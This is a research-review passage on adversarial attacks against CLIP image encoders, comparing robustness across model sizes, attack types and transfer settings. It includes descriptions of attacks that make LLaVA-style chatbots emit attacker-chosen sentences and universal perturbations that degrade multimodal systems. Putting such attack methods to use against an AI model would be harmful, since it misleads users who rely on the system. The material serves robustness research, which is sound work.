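In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336, which has the same architecture as the L/14 but takes 336-pixel images. They ran the same two kinds of APGD for 100 steps each, at 4/255, on 1,000 random images from each of 15 datasets. The encoder's accuracy under attack was zero on every dataset. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 76.6%.

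The same paper has results for LLaVA, a chatbot that passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model and doesn't use zero-shot classification. At 4/255, accuracy on a set of questions about photographs fell from 71.5% to 0.3%, and at 8/255 it fell to zero. Wang and colleagues then tried to make the chatbot produce a sentence of the attacker's choosing, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They used six target texts with ten images each, and all 60 attempts succeeded at 4/255. The attacks went through the whole chatbot, so the language model may be partly responsible for the failures, but the weakness clearly isn't confined to comparing images with class names.

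*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the full AutoAttack on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, at the small end of the range, across 14 datasets. Clean accuracy averaged 62.0%. At 2/255, accuracy under attack averaged about 0.02% and ranged from 0.00% to 0.08% across datasets. At 4/255, the average was also 0.02%.

Even this tiny remaining accuracy probably doesn't reflect robustness. On five of the 14 datasets, it is identical at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, although fewer images should resist the attack as the budget grows. If the usual test sets were used, the figures for textures, flowers and aircraft each correspond to a single image. The most likely explanation seems to be that the attack or the scoring failed in a few cases.

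Xing and colleagues also tested two attacks weaker than AutoAttack: ten-step PGD and CW. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses a loss based on the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. At 2/255 on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, CW left 6.33% of images correctly classified and AutoAttack left 0.05%. On Stanford Cars, CW left 2.30% at 2/255 and 2.41% at 4/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, since every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. When robust accuracy is near zero, comparing encoders with CW alone could show differences of several points that reflect only how often the attack fails.

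Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) tested the same ViT-B/32 at 8/255 in *ReACT-CLIP*, using ten-step PGD on 12 datasets. Average accuracy fell from 66.5% on clean images to 0.07% at 4/255 and 0.03% at 8/255. Xing and colleagues' separate PGD results, averaged over the same 12 datasets, also give 0.07% at 4/255. PGD with so few steps is a fairly weak attack, but a stronger one could only lower accuracies that are already near zero.

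The table collects these results. "Not tested" means that none of the four papers attacked an undefended encoder of that kind at 2/255 or more, though other papers may have.

| Encoder | Image-encoder parameters | Training data | Recipe | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 0.09B | OpenAI, 400M pairs | contrastive, 224 px | AutoAttack, 2/255 and 4/255, 14 datasets | 62.0% | 0.02% at both | Xing and colleagues |
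| B/32 | 0.09B | OpenAI, 400M pairs | contrastive, 224 px | PGD, 8/255, 12 datasets | 66.5% | 0.03% | Malik and colleagues |
| L/14 | 0.30B | OpenAI, 400M pairs | contrastive, 224 px | two APGD attacks, 2/255, ImageNet | 76.4% | 0.0% | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| L/14-336 | 0.30B | OpenAI, 400M pairs | contrastive, 336 px | two APGD attacks, 4/255, ImageNet | 76.6% | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
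| H/14 | 0.63B | LAION-2B | contrastive, 224 px, 32B samples seen | two APGD attacks, 2/255, ImageNet | 77.2% | 0.0% | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| g/14 | about 1.0B | LAION-2B | contrastive, 224 px, 12B samples seen | two APGD attacks, 2/255, ImageNet | 77.8% | 0.0% | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| bigG/14 | about 1.8B | LAION-2B | contrastive | not tested | | | |
| DataComp L/14 | 0.30B | DataComp-1B | contrastive, heavily filtered pairs | not tested | | | |
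| MetaCLIP and Perception Encoder | up to 1.9B | web pairs balanced by caption text | contrastive | not tested | | | |
| SigLIP and SigLIP 2 | 0.1B to 1.1B | WebLI, 10B pairs | separate score for each pair | not tested | | | |
| EVA-CLIP | up to 17.5B | 2B pairs | starts from training on masked images | not tested | | | |

The largest encoder tested is about eleven times the size of the smallest, and the number of image-text pairs used in training varies by a factor of about six. All the encoders were trained on OpenAI's data or LAION-2B with the original contrastive loss. The table is therefore a reasonable test of size up to a billion parameters, but a rather poor test of training recipe. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say the compute required led them to leave out bigG's image encoder and the largest EVA-CLIP models, which would have extended the size range the most.

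### What a row of zeros can show

Suppose an encoder's true robust accuracy is p, and an experimenter attacks n randomly chosen images. The chance that none survives is $(1-p)^n$. The largest p that is still compatible with seeing no survivors, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For n = 1,000 this gives 0.3%, so if none of 1,000 images survive, the true robust accuracy is below about 0.3% for the attack used and the dataset sampled. The same reasoning applied to all 15,000 images in the L/14-336 experiments puts that model's average robust accuracy at 4/255 below 0.02%. A weak attack can only overstate robust accuracy, so a stronger one could not lower a result of zero.

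A bound of 0.3% is enough to settle the practical question for the encoders in the table. If going from the L/14 to the g/14 had raised robust accuracy at 2/255 by even one point, a thousand images would almost certainly have shown it.

The bound doesn't show which encoder is more robust, though. If one had a true robust accuracy of 0.01% and another 0.02%, the second would be twice as robust, but a test on a thousand images would most likely measure zero for both. Statisticians call this a floor effect, in which scores are too close to the minimum for a test to distinguish them. An 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 235,000 images for each encoder, almost five times the size of ImageNet's validation set. Of those, about 24 would survive the attack on the first encoder and 47 on the second.

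The log-normal model of distances from the discussion of theory gives a rough estimate of how much robustness can vary while measured accuracy under attack stays at zero. Assuming the same spread of 0.6 and an encoder that classifies 77% of 1,000 images correctly before the attack, if no images survive at 2/255, the median distance to misclassification among the correctly classified images is probably below about 0.4/255. It could be almost anywhere below that. If a larger encoder tripled the median from 0.1/255 to 0.3/255, both encoders would more likely than not still have zero survivors.

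Under the same model, an encoder with about 80% clean accuracy would need a median distance of around 1/255 to reach 10% robust accuracy at 2/255. That is at least two and a half times the 0.4/255 limit, and an untested recipe would need an increase of roughly that size to reach a respectable robust accuracy in the table. As before, these figures depend on the assumed spread and are only a rough guide.

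### Whether the budget is too harsh

One could object that 2/255 is more than any reasonable encoder could withstand, in which case we learn little about CLIP from its scores of zero.

The encoders already fail at a budget of 2/255, where each colour value changes by less than 1% of the full range. A change that small is hard to see on an ordinary photograph. Wang and colleagues displayed adversarial images made at larger budgets, up to 16/255, and noted that the artefacts grew more noticeable as the budget rose, though less so for attacks on OpenAI's unmodified encoder. They showed only a few examples and ran no test with human viewers, which is too little evidence to call changes of 8/255 invisible.

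Adversarially fine-tuned versions of the same L/14, H/14 and g/14 architectures still classify between 42% and 48% of ImageNet images correctly at 2/255. The altered images evidently still contain enough information to identify the object, and networks of these sizes can use it. The unmodified encoders fail because they were not trained to do so.

A perturbation budget of 2/255 is quite modest as a standard of security. The objection that it is too large is stronger when researchers are comparing undefended encoders with one another. To find out whether larger encoders take even slightly larger perturbations to fool, researchers have to reduce the budget until the encoders still classify some of the attacked images correctly.

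## Smallest successful changes and budgets up to 1/255

The undefended encoders tested at 2/255 all score about zero, so researchers have to compare them in one of two other ways. They can lower the budget to 1/255 or less and count the images the encoder still classifies correctly, or they can drop the fixed budget and find the smallest change that causes an error for each image. Both methods show differences between encoders, but several of those differences have little to do with resisting an attacker.

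### Six encoders from 2021

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses both a fixed budget and a search for the smallest successful change. Its benchmark, RoZ, covers six image encoders that OpenAI released in 2021, all trained on the same 400 million pairs. Two are ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. The other four are convolutional networks: ResNet50, the deeper ResNet101, and two enlarged versions of ResNet50 called x4 and x16, which use roughly four and sixteen times its computation. ResNet50, x4 and x16 therefore form a small series in which model size grows while the training data stays fixed, which is rare in this literature.

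RoZ includes ten optimised attacks, which Wang and colleagues ran on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images. Four are transfer attacks. Two, NES and SPSA, see only the model's scores and estimate gradients from random probes. The remaining four are white-box attacks:

- FGSM takes one step of the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.
- BIM takes many small steps, much like PGD. Wang and colleagues used 12 at a fixed budget and 20 when searching for the smallest change.
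- MIM is BIM with momentum.
- DeepFool treats the scores as linear around the current image, calculates the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, takes it, and repeats up to 50 times.

For each attack, they reported the median size of the smallest successful change and the accuracy left at 8/255. The table converts the DeepFool medians to units of 1/255 and gives ranges in brackets because the published medians have only one significant digit.

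| Encoder | Clean accuracy | DeepFool median, in units of 1/255 | FGSM at 8/255 | BIM at 8/255 | NES at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 59.9% | 0.05 (0.04 to 0.06) | 5.9% | 0% | 30.5% |
| ResNet101 | 62.3% | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.09) | 8.6% | 0% | 36.2% |
| ResNet50x4 | 66.3% | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.09) | 12.2% | 0% | 37.6% |
| ResNet50x16 | 70.7% | 0.13 (0.11 to 0.14) | 14.6% | 0% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 0.20 (0.19 to 0.22) | 10.2% | 0% | 41.0% |
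| ViT-B/16 | 66.9% | 0.23 (0.22 to 0.24) | 6.7% | 0% | 42.8% |

As fractions of the full pixel range, the medians for ResNet50, x4 and x16 are 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0005. The x16 median is nominally 2.5 times the ResNet50 median, but the published figures are rounded to four decimal places, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7. The x4 median could be anywhere from equal to the ResNet50 median to 2.3 times as large.

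Wang and colleagues also tested every encoder after replacing OpenAI's hand-written text prompts with ones optimised for accuracy by a search procedure. This changes the class boundaries but not the image encoder. No median moved by more than 0.0001, but that was enough to take x4 from 0.0003 to 0.0004. A difference of 0.0001 between encoders is therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size. ResNet50 and x16 differ by 0.0003.

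It shrinks on other images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the median smallest successful change was 0.0002 for ResNet50, 0.0003 for x4 and x16, and 0.0020 for both ViTs. ViT-B/32 also has a larger median than x16 on ImageNet, although it needs far less computation per image. In these six encoders, the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer makes more difference than a sixteenfold increase in computation.

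BIM gives a median of 0.001 on ImageNet for all six encoders, but this doesn't show that encoder size has no effect. The medians are rounded to three decimals, so 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and the encoders could differ threefold. For ResNet50, BIM's median is also at least twice DeepFool's, so BIM missed smaller changes that would have succeeded.

The benchmark also compares CLIP with ordinary supervised classifiers. On ImageNet, a supervised ResNet50 had a DeepFool median of 0.0020, ten times that of CLIP's ResNet50, and a supervised ViT-B/32 had 0.0049, six times that of CLIP's ViT-B/32. CLIP's much larger training set evidently did not produce longer distances by itself. The supervised models had learned from labelled examples of exactly these 1,000 classes, which probably widens their margins, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra data shortened CLIP's distances.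 On CIFAR-10, the supervised ResNet50 did worse than CLIP's, with a median of 0.0001 against 0.0002.

### Trends that come from weak attacks

At a budget of 8/255, larger encoders are more robust to FGSM but not to BIM, which reduces the accuracy of all three encoders to zero in twelve steps. Under FGSM, accuracy rises from 5.9% for ResNet50 to 14.6% for x16. Higher clean accuracy explains only a small part of this increase, because the share of initially correct images that survive the attack also rises, from 10% for ResNet50 to 18% for x4 and 21% for x16.

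FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to predict what happens 8/255 away. If the gradient changes direction on the way, the step can land on an image that the encoder still gets right, even though many other images inside the ε-ball would have fooled it. The share of images that survive FGSM therefore reflects how poorly one long step works on a given encoder. This explains why FGSM ranks x16 above both ViTs while DeepFool ranks it below them. The disagreement is extreme on CIFAR-10, where FGSM leaves 62.8% for x16 and 26.8% for ViT-B/32, even though ViT-B/32's median DeepFool distance is about seven times longer.

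NES shows a similar rise at 8/255, from 30.5% to 37.6% and 49.0%. Dividing by clean accuracy gives survival rates of 51%, 57% and 69%. If x16 had kept ResNet50's survival rate, its robust accuracy would have been 36%. So of the 18.5 points gained, about 5.5 come from higher clean accuracy and 13 from images that withstood this attack more often. (The clean accuracies come from the full validation set and the attacked images are a sample, so these figures could be off by a point or two.)

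Part of the 13-point rise may reflect the attack's difficulty with larger inputs. OpenAI's x16 takes 384-pixel images, which have 2.9 times as many colour values as 224-pixel ones. When an attacker estimates a gradient from a fixed number of random probes, the estimate's alignment with the true gradient falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of values, here by a factor of 1.7. An attack like NES is therefore weaker relative to a white-box attack on the larger encoder. DeepFool's longer distances suggest that some of the rise is real. The rise could help against an attacker who can send only a limited number of queries, but at 8/255 it gives no protection against one who has the weights.

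Another possible explanation for good results is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are too small or erratic to guide an attack even though harmful changes exist nearby. A simple check is whether white-box attacks do better than attacks that use no gradients, as they should, since the white-box attacker knows more. In Wang and colleagues' results, a supervised ViT-B/16 clearly fails this check on CIFAR-10. It kept 91.1% accuracy under BIM, a white-box attack, at 8/255, but 83.9% under NES, which uses no gradients, and 0% under DeepFool. Either the gradients were misleading or the attack code had a fault, and testing with BIM alone would have made the model look remarkably robust. All six CLIP encoders pass the check on ImageNet, where their accuracy is 0% under BIM and between 30% and 49% under NES.

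In another RoZ test, with no pixel budget, Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet image and counted how often the model predicted that class. The rate was 40% for ResNet50, 44% for ResNet50x4 and 50% for ResNet50x16, so the larger encoders were easier to fool by this measure, which may be because they are better at reading text.

### Results at 1/255

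More recent papers on defences report results for undefended encoders at 1/255, mostly ViT-B/32. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 20-step PGD on 15 datasets. Average accuracy fell from 64.9% to 7.2%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy under attack varied widely, from 38.5% on STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals in ten classes, and 22.0% on Caltech101 to below 0.3% on aircraft models, satellite images, tissue samples and cars. The datasets where accuracy stayed higher tend to have few or easily separated classes, which leaves larger margins.

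Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, ran a 10-step PGD attack at the same budget on those 15 datasets and one more. Their clean accuracies are close to the ones above, which suggests they used the same ViT-B/32. Average accuracy under attack on the 15 shared datasets was 2.9%, well under half the figure Dong and colleagues obtained with 20 steps. More steps normally make PGD stronger, so the number of steps can't explain why Dong and colleagues' figure is higher.

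About two-thirds of the gap comes from STL10, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller than the encoder's input. On CIFAR-10, one paper reports 10.6% and the other 0.7%. The difference could come from whether images are enlarged before or after the attack. An attacker can change 150,528 values in a 32-pixel image that has already been enlarged, but only 3,072 if the attack comes first, and each of those changes then spreads over a block of the encoder's input. Xing, Zhao and Sebe note that preprocessing strongly affects fine-tuned models on these same three datasets, though they don't test whether it explains a gap like this one. Whatever the cause, two papers can differ by a factor of 2.5 on what appears to be the same checkpoint at the same budget, so comparing a small encoder's score from one paper with a large encoder's score from another would be unreliable.

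Survival rates also depend on the attack's loss function. Xing, Zhao and Sebe found that survival on Stanford Cars rose from 0.02% under PGD to 2.38% under CW. CW left about the same share of images correct on that dataset at 2/255 and 4/255 in the ViT-B/32 tests described earlier, so the images that survived almost certainly come from runs in which the attack failed. Stronger attacks lower the scores at 1/255 too. On textures, PGD left about 3% of images correct in both papers, while AutoAttack left about one image correct in the earlier tests.

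*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests a defence on ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, which allows a direct comparison of the two sizes. The figures below are for the undefended encoders, grouped by type of dataset.

| Datasets | B/32 clean | B/32 attacked | L/14 clean | L/14 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 76.7% | 4.0% | 83.7% | 4.0% |
| Fine-grained categories | 71.8% | 0.3% | 84.2% | 0.3% |
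| Scenes | 38.8% | 0.4% | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Specialised domains | 35.9% | 6.6% | 46.8% | 0.3% |

The budget is probably 1/255. The paper describes 4/255 as its larger budget, and three of the four B/32 scores are close to the averages from Xing, Zhao and Sebe's results for similar groups of datasets at 1/255 (6.0%, 0.7% and 0.6%). The fourth score, on specialised domains, is 6.6%, compared with their average of 0.8%. This mismatch makes the only large difference between the two encoders, which favours the smaller one, look more like an attack failure than a real advantage.

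Clean accuracy rose by 6 to 12 points from B/32 to L/14, but accuracy under attack did not rise in any group. The result for general objects is the most informative because enough images survive for a change to show. Of the initially correct images, 5.2% survived on the B/32 and 4.8% on the L/14. Under the earlier log-normal model with a spread of 0.6, 20% longer distances would have raised survival from 5% to about 9%, and doubled distances to about 32%. These estimates are rough because the results are averaged over several datasets, but a large gain from B/32 to L/14 would be hard to miss. The L/14 also uses 14-pixel patches instead of 32-pixel ones, which could hide a benefit from its extra layers only if the smaller patches cancelled it.

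*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), reports results for small ℓ2 budgets. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels. Spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 equals 0.33/255 per colour value, and 1.0 equals 0.66/255. ViT-B/32's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.2% on clean images to 1.4% at a budget of 0.5 and 0.2% at 1.0. Its average accuracy over eight other datasets fell from 70.3% to 4.0% and 1.5% at the same budgets. On crop diseases, satellite images and skin lesions, accuracy was zero at both budgets.

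| Encoder | Budget and attack | Test images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 1/255, PGD, 20 steps | ImageNet | 59.1% | 1.5% | Dong and colleagues |
| B/32 | 1/255, PGD, 20 steps | 15 datasets | 64.9% | 7.2% | Dong and colleagues |
| probably B/32 | 1/255, PGD, 10 steps | ImageNet | 59.7% | 1.2% | Xing, Zhao and Sebe |
| probably B/32 | 1/255, PGD, 10 steps | 16 datasets | 61.5% | 2.7% | Xing, Zhao and Sebe |
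| B/32 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ImageNet | 58.2% | 1.4% | Choi and colleagues |
| B/32 | ℓ2, 1.0 | ImageNet | 58.2% | 0.2% | Choi and colleagues |

These results are weak evidence about the effect of scale. Almost all of them concern one small encoder, and the only size comparison stops at L/14, which has about 300 million parameters. None of them covers H/14, g/14 or any larger encoder at budgets below 2/255.

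### Accuracy, resolution, patch size and precision

That leaves the DeepFool medians as the best sign of a gain from size, and some of that gain may have other causes.

Higher clean accuracy can raise the median distance even if the encoder resists attack no better. Wang and colleagues took their medians over all samples, and an image that the encoder already misclassifies has distance zero. If they counted such images as zeros, about 40% of ResNet50's distances are zero, and its median falls about a sixth of the way up its correctly classified images, ranked by distance. For x16, 29% are zero, and the median falls 29% of the way up. With a log-normal spread of 0.6, that shift alone raises the median by a factor of 1.3, even if both encoders have the same distances for correctly classified images. This reduces the nominal factor of 2.5 to about 1.9. The correction may be slightly too large,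 because the extra images that x16 gets right are probably hard ones with short distances.

The larger encoder's higher input resolution should make it less robust. OpenAI increased width, depth and resolution together, and x16 takes images with 384 pixels per side instead of 224. By the square-root rule that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived, distances should be about 1.7 times shorter at the higher resolution. They were longer, so either the rule doesn't apply to these networks or the added width and depth more than offset the effect of resolution. Training and testing x16's architecture at 224 pixels would help distinguish between these explanations.

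Patch size makes little visible difference. The median is 0.0009 for ViT-B/16 and 0.0008 for ViT-B/32. Because these figures are rounded, the actual difference could be anywhere from zero to 27%, and the clean-accuracy effect would account for about 9%. Results from the other attacks are mixed. Under NES, 64% of initially correct images stay correct on B/16 and 65% on B/32. B/16 does slightly better under SPSA, and B/32 does better under FGSM.

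Numerical precision is a concern at distances this short. Many people run CLIP-style encoders in half precision, a 16-bit number format that saves memory. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring half-precision numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a bright pixel either stays the same or changes by more than 0.0002. Rounding is unlikely to have created the trend in RoZ, because it would block the smallest changes first and make ResNet50, the encoder with the shortest distances, look more robust than it is. But anyone measuring medians of 0.0002 should use 32-bit arithmetic. The problem is much smaller at 1/255, which is about eight half-precision steps for a bright pixel.

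### What the distances imply below 1/255

The papers above don't report scores for undefended models at 0.25/255 or 0.5/255, where a difference in distance should be easiest to see. The table below gives rough estimates of robust accuracy on ImageNet, based on the DeepFool medians. The estimates assume the log-normal model with a spread of 0.6 and count misclassified images as zeros.

| Encoder | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
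|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| ResNet50x16 | 20% | 3% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 43% | 15% | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 47% | 18% | 2.5% |

Real attacks on ViT-B/32 at 1/255 left 1.2% and 1.5%. The estimate is slightly higher, as expected, because DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distances. This check on one encoder doesn't validate the other rows, but it suggests that the numbers are of the right order.

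If they are, ResNet50 and ResNet50x16 would differ by 17 points at 0.25/255, by 3 points at 0.5/255, and by about a tenth of a point at 1/255. The gain would be real at all three budgets, but at 2/255 it would be too small for any feasible test to detect.

### What an image file can store

Such a gain has limited practical value because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attacker adds 0.2 to a stored value of 120 and saves the file, the result rounds back to 120. Adding 0.7 gives 121 after rounding, and that full step exceeds any budget below 1/255. An attacker who has to submit an 8-bit image at the encoder's own resolution therefore can't change anything within those budgets, so the 17-point gain estimated for 0.25/255 adds no protection against that attacker.

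Shrinking a photograph is a small exception to this argument. If software shrinks an image by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, raising one pixel by a single step raises the block's average by a sixteenth of a step. An attacker can then make very fine changes to the encoder's input, provided the software keeps the averages as decimals. Common image libraries round them to whole numbers, which prevents most of these fine changes. Someone who can feed decimal values directly into the encoder avoids this limit, but would normally have to control the system already.

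The smallest meaningful attack on an image file changes each pixel value by at most one step up or down, which is a budget of 1/255. At that budget, ViT-B/32 still classifies between 1% and 2% of ImageNet images correctly. For it to withstand the attack on half of the images it normally classifies correctly, the typical smallest successful change would have to be about three times as large as the DeepFool results suggest. An attacker could then raise the budget to 2/255, which is still hard to see.

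## Attacks transferred from other encoders

White-box attacks at 2/255 leave undefended encoders with almost no correct answers, so they can't show which encoder is harder to fool. Transfer attacks, which are computed on a different encoder (the surrogate), do show differences, even with much larger perturbations. These differences are harder to interpret, because a target may resist the attack either because it is robust or because it is too unlike the surrogate.

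### What a failed transfer measures

The linear approximation used earlier for the minimum adversarial distance r makes the problem concrete. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the target's margin and $h_k$ the gradient of the surrogate's. An attacker who follows the surrogate moves each colour value by ε against the sign of $h_k$, so the target's margin drops by $\varepsilon\sum_k g_k\,\mathrm{sign}(h_k)$ instead of the full $\varepsilon\sum_k |g_k|$. With ρ for the ratio of the two,

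$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k g_k\,\mathrm{sign}(h_k)}{\sum_k |g_k|}, \qquad r_{\text{transfer}} \approx \frac{r}{\rho}$$

ρ is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign everywhere and about 0 if their signs are unrelated. If the signs agree on 55% of the gradient's total weight, ρ is 0.1, and a target that a white-box attacker can fool at 0.25/255 takes a transferred change of about 2.5/255 to fool. If agreement drops to 52.5%, the required change doubles to 5/255, although the target is no more robust. A target with twice the minimum distance and 55% agreement would also require 5/255. The approximation is rough at these budgets, and practical transfer attacks do more than follow one gradient, but in those attacks too, a larger required change could mean either a more robust target or lower agreement.

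Attacks can become much less effective when transferred to another encoder. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports attacks on image-caption search, measuring success as the share of correct matches that drop out of the top ten results. An attack that alters both image and caption, computed on a CLIP model with a ViT, succeeded on 76% to 94% of matches for that model, depending on the dataset and search direction. On a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, the same attack succeeded on 7% to 42%. An attack that altered only the caption succeeded on 6% to 39% there, so altering the image added about three points at most. The lower transfer rates are not evidence that the convolutional encoder is robust, since all of OpenAI's convolutional encoders in the RoZ benchmark fell to 0% under a white-box attack.

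Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, describe this failure as overfitting to the surrogate. Models with different architectures, losses and training data rely on different visual features, so a change tuned closely to one model may disrupt features that another hardly uses. The surrogate's training also affects transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks computed on 36 adversarially trained models, both convolutional networks and ViTs, transfer much better than attacks computed on normally trained ones. The finding isn't specific to CLIP, but it means that a model that withstands attacks from ordinary surrogates can still be vulnerable to attacks from better-chosen ones.

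### One pattern against nine encoders

The broadest transfer test on CLIP-style encoders uses a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern added to every image. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed such patterns in *X-Transfer Attacks* with a budget of 12/255, above the standard range. Their method adjusts a single pattern until it moves images' vectors away from their original positions on many surrogate encoders. At each step it concentrates on the surrogates that the current pattern fools least. They used pools of 16, 32 and 64 surrogates and compared the resulting patterns with one computed on a single surrogate.

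They tested the patterns on nine encoders outside the pools. Five were OpenAI's ResNet50, ResNet101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The others were a SigLIP ViT-B/16, EVA-CLIP's E/14, MetaCLIP's ViT-bigG/14, and a ViT-H/14 trained with CLIPA, a recipe that saves computation by shortening the input sequences.

Huang and colleagues define the success rate as the drop from clean to attacked accuracy, divided by clean accuracy. This is slightly lower than the usual attack success rate if the pattern also turns some wrong answers into right ones. The table gives averages over the nine targets.

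| Surrogates in the pool | ImageNet | STL10 | CIFAR-100 | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 19.2% | 88.3% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 46.8% | 97.5% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 50.4% | 97.6% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 63.4% | 57.1% | 97.8% | 75.6% |

An encoder with 78% clean accuracy on ImageNet would still classify about 29% of images correctly after a relative drop of 63.4%. White-box attacks reduce accuracy to roughly zero with a sixth of the perturbation budget. The transfer figures therefore measure how well one shared pattern works on these encoders, and worst-case accuracy is much lower.

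Transfer results also depend heavily on the attack method. Two earlier published patterns, AdvCLIP and C-PGC, both came from OpenAI's ViT-B/16, yet the first lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.5% on average and the second by 40.4%. The surrogate's architecture matters too. Patterns from convolutional surrogates did poorly against ViTs, while patterns from ViTs did transfer to convolutional targets. Testing only with a ResNet surrogate would therefore make ViTs look much more robust than they are.

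### Small and large targets

Huang and colleagues plot the results for each target in charts and tabulate only the averages over the nine target encoders. These averages still give a minimum loss for each encoder. No encoder can lose more than 100% of its accuracy, so if the average loss is a%, the most resistant encoder must have lost at least (9a − 800)%. On CIFAR-100, the average loss is 97.8%, so every target, including MetaCLIP's bigG, lost at least 80% of its accuracy.

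The limit is even tighter for patterns designed to make the encoder choose a description picked by the attacker. With a pool of only 16, these patterns succeeded on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images on average across the nine encoders, so the success rate can't have been much below 99% for any of them. However, CIFAR-10 images are easy to attack because they are small. They become blurry when enlarged to 224 pixels, so they probably have little fine detail to interfere with the pattern.

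The ImageNet averages do not show how much the targets differ. A mean fall of 63.4% could come from nine similar results, or from falls of 100% for the five OpenAI encoders and 18% for the other four.

Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial patches, which cover part of the image and can change each covered pixel by any amount. With 64 surrogates, the patch lowered ImageNet accuracy by 99.9% on average, so the weakest and strongest targets could differ by about one point at most. With 16 surrogates, the average was 48.1%, which leaves room for a much wider gap. Huang and colleagues also reduced the penalty on patch size for the larger pools, so the 64-surrogate patch may have worked better partly because it was bigger. The results therefore don't show that a larger pool alone removes the differences between encoders.

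Huang and colleagues tabulate results on chatbots and captioning models separately, which allows another rough comparison. Two of the four systems use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as their image encoder, and two use the larger EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14. The figures below are averages of the relative fall in score over two captioning and two question-answering datasets, for patterns at 12/255.

| System | Image encoder | 1 surrogate | 16 | 32 | 64 |
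|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI L/14 | 28% | 33% | 41% | 43% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI L/14 | 17% | 24% | 30% | 32% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP G/14 | 9% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP G/14 | 26% | 45% | 54% | 59% |

With one surrogate, the systems built on the larger encoder lost less on average than those built on the smaller one (18% against 22%). They lost slightly more with 16 surrogates (31% against 28%) and with 64 (39% against 37%). The pool of 16 included an EVA-CLIP encoder, so the larger encoder's advantage with one surrogate may have arisen because that surrogate was less similar to it. I would not give this comparison much weight when choosing an encoder.

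MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 share an image encoder but differ by 40 points with the largest pool, so the rest of the system evidently matters far more than the difference between the two encoders. Both take larger images than the other two systems, so Huang and colleagues had to stretch the pattern to fit.

### Why some encoders were harder to fool

Of the 64 surrogate encoders in the pool, the ten that the attack selected most often included ViT-H/14 encoders trained on MetaCLIP or DFN data, which means that these were hard for the pattern to fool. Only two of the ten were ViT-L/14 encoders, although that was the most common architecture in the pool. Huang and colleagues attribute this to larger encoders trained on extensive data generalising better, which makes them harder for a universal pattern to fool.

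These encoders may instead be harder to fool only because they are less similar to the rest of the pool. The method searches for a pattern that works across the whole pool, so encoders that resemble many others are easier to fool than unusual ones. Of the 64 surrogates, 28 were trained on LAION datasets, seven on MetaCLIP's and three on DFN's.

Huang and colleagues list the training data of the most frequently selected encoders as MetaCLIP, DFN, CommonPool or DataComp, and Merged-2B, which EVA-CLIP uses. If the list is complete, the top ten included none of the 28 encoders trained on LAION, and ten random picks would miss all of them only about one time in 600. Those 28 include an H/14, two g/14s, a bigG and an EVA-CLIP E/14, so size alone didn't make an encoder hard to fool. The pattern fits the unfamiliarity explanation, but it would also fit a real benefit from better-filtered training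 data.

Selection frequency is also an imperfect measure of robustness. The method scores a surrogate by the similarity between its vectors for the original and altered images, but encoders can differ in whether the label changes at a given similarity. Choosing surrogates at random from the pool of 16 gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the method's choices, so concentrating on hard surrogates helped only a little.

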